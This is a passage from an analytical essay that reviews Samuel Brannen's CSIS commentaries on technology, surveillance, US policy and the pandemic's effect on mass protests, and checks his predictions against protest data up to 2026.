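Governments responded with technology too, in what Brannen described as "an offense-defense arms race". They tried to ban encrypted apps or get access to the messages, and protesters looked for new tools. Russia, China and Iran were the most active. They spread disinformation about protesters at home and exported surveillance technology, policing tactics and advice to other governments. Brannen thought they wanted influence over rulers who would then be beholden to them. He said Russia had more or less advertised its help at a 2019 summit with African leaders, from digital experts to the mercenaries of the Wagner Group. The three countries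 also sometimes meddled uninvited in protests abroad by exploiting existing political divisions.

Brannen expected the pandemic to help governments. In his April 2020 CSIS commentary, *Will Covid-19 End the Age of Mass Protests?*, he warned that governments were tracking phones to contain the virus and could now collect more biometric data (measurements of people's bodies). China and Russia had extended their use of facial recognition in the name of public health. Encryption offers little protection against such surveillance because it hides the content of messages but not a phone's location or a face recorded on camera.

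Controls on technology can also provoke protests. Lebanon's government dropped a planned tax on WhatsApp calls in 2019 after protests, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker* lists a protest in Albania in March 2025 over a year-long ban on TikTok.

In April 2020, Brannen wrote that technology companies had "a special responsibility" to keep governments and extreme political groups from abusing their tools. He did not say whether a company should, for example, refuse a government's demand for a protester's data.

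He returned to the subject in March 2021 in CSIS's *Global Political Protests and the Future of Democracy*, written with Riley McCabe, a research intern in his group. They urged the White House, the State Department and the intelligence agencies to explore "deeper and more transparent coordination" with the major platforms to protect the digital rights of peaceful activists while limiting disinformation from violent governments and groups. Those goals can conflict. A company that can't read encrypted messages can't check them for disinformation, and activists may stop trusting a platform that works with American intelligence. Brannen had acknowledged on the podcast that the apps protesters relied on could also help terrorists and criminals evade the police, but he proposed no rule for dealing with the problem.

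### American policy

The report mainly criticized the US government for treating each wave of protest as an anomaly. The government therefore had no systematic response and had not expanded its capacity to support democracy or counter the spread of authoritarian tactics. Brannen thought many of the necessary tools already existed in foreign aid and diplomacy, but nobody had worked out how to apply them to protest movements. He suggested a congressional hearing as a first step.

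His advice became more specific after Joe Biden took office. Brannen and McCabe wanted more joint action with other democracies, such as the recent sanctions on Russia over the poisoning and imprisonment of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. They also wanted the new National Security Strategy to support the right to protest, which the interim version had not mentioned. Neither this commentary nor the one from April 2020 discusses the obvious risk that open American support makes it easier for a government to call protesters foreign agents.

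### Covid-19 and the protests since

In April 2020, when streets around the world were nearly empty, Brannen argued that the pandemic would not end the trend of mass protests, because it was making the old grievances worse. Health workers in Colombia were walking out, and Brazilians were banging pots at their windows over President Bolsonaro's handling of the virus. Brannen expected a new surge, perhaps larger than the last, "once the health crisis ebbs". He went further in his interview with Hare, saying that protests would "explode" as soon as it was safe "and perhaps even before".

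Brannen was right that mass protests would return but mostly wrong to tie their return to the end of the pandemic. Press and Carothers (2020), in *Worldwide Protests in 2020*, found that the lull in protests lasted only a few weeks. By April, significant new protests against governments were starting about once every four days, and in both October and November there were twice as many as in the same month of 2019. The pandemic also gave people new reasons to protest, with demonstrations against lockdowns in at least 26 countries.

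He was also wrong about Hong Kong. He had written that the movement's return was a matter of "when, not if", but that summer Beijing imposed a national security law, and by March 2021 he and McCabe were calling the law the movement's "totalitarian conclusion". Repression worked in Hong Kong, although his 2019 commentary had claimed that the energy behind leaderless movements survives even when authoritarian governments crush them.

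Brannen's figures don't settle whether protest spread to more countries in 2020. He and McCabe counted mass protest movements in 68 countries that year. For 2019, he had given two numbers, about 39 countries on the podcast and 114 in April. The 2020 count is well above the first number and 40 percent below the second. The counts are probably based on different definitions, so they can't support the 2021 commentary's claim that protests were still increasing across countries.

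Carnegie's tracker allows a better comparison, although it covers only protests its researchers judge significant. It listed more than 107 new protests in the twelve months before its September 9, 2026 update, over twice as many as in 2019. Growth of 11.5 percent a year would also have slightly more than doubled the total by then. However, much of the increase came in 2020, and some may reflect more thorough tracking. Protests have also not been reaching more countries recently. Lee and Carothers (2025) reported new demonstrations in more than seventy countries in 2025, while the tracker's latest twelve-month figure is more than 57.

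Ortiz, Burke and Berrada wrote in *2026, the Year of Protests* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people had taken to the streets that year and that the number of national general strikes was among the highest in decades.

Recent protesters also resemble the ones Brannen described in 2019. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Global Gen Z Protests Have Shocked and Transformed Governments* covers young people in Madagascar, Morocco, Nepal, Peru and elsewhere who used social media to organize against corruption, inequality and a lack of opportunity. Their results were mixed, though protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh overturned the political order. Brannen had hoped that protest would lead into electoral politics, and Serbia comes closest to this. After two years of mass demonstrations, a student-led movement there defeated Aleksandar Vučić with its own list of candidates. Dimitar Bechev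 wrote for Carnegie that the movement now has to deliver on its promises.
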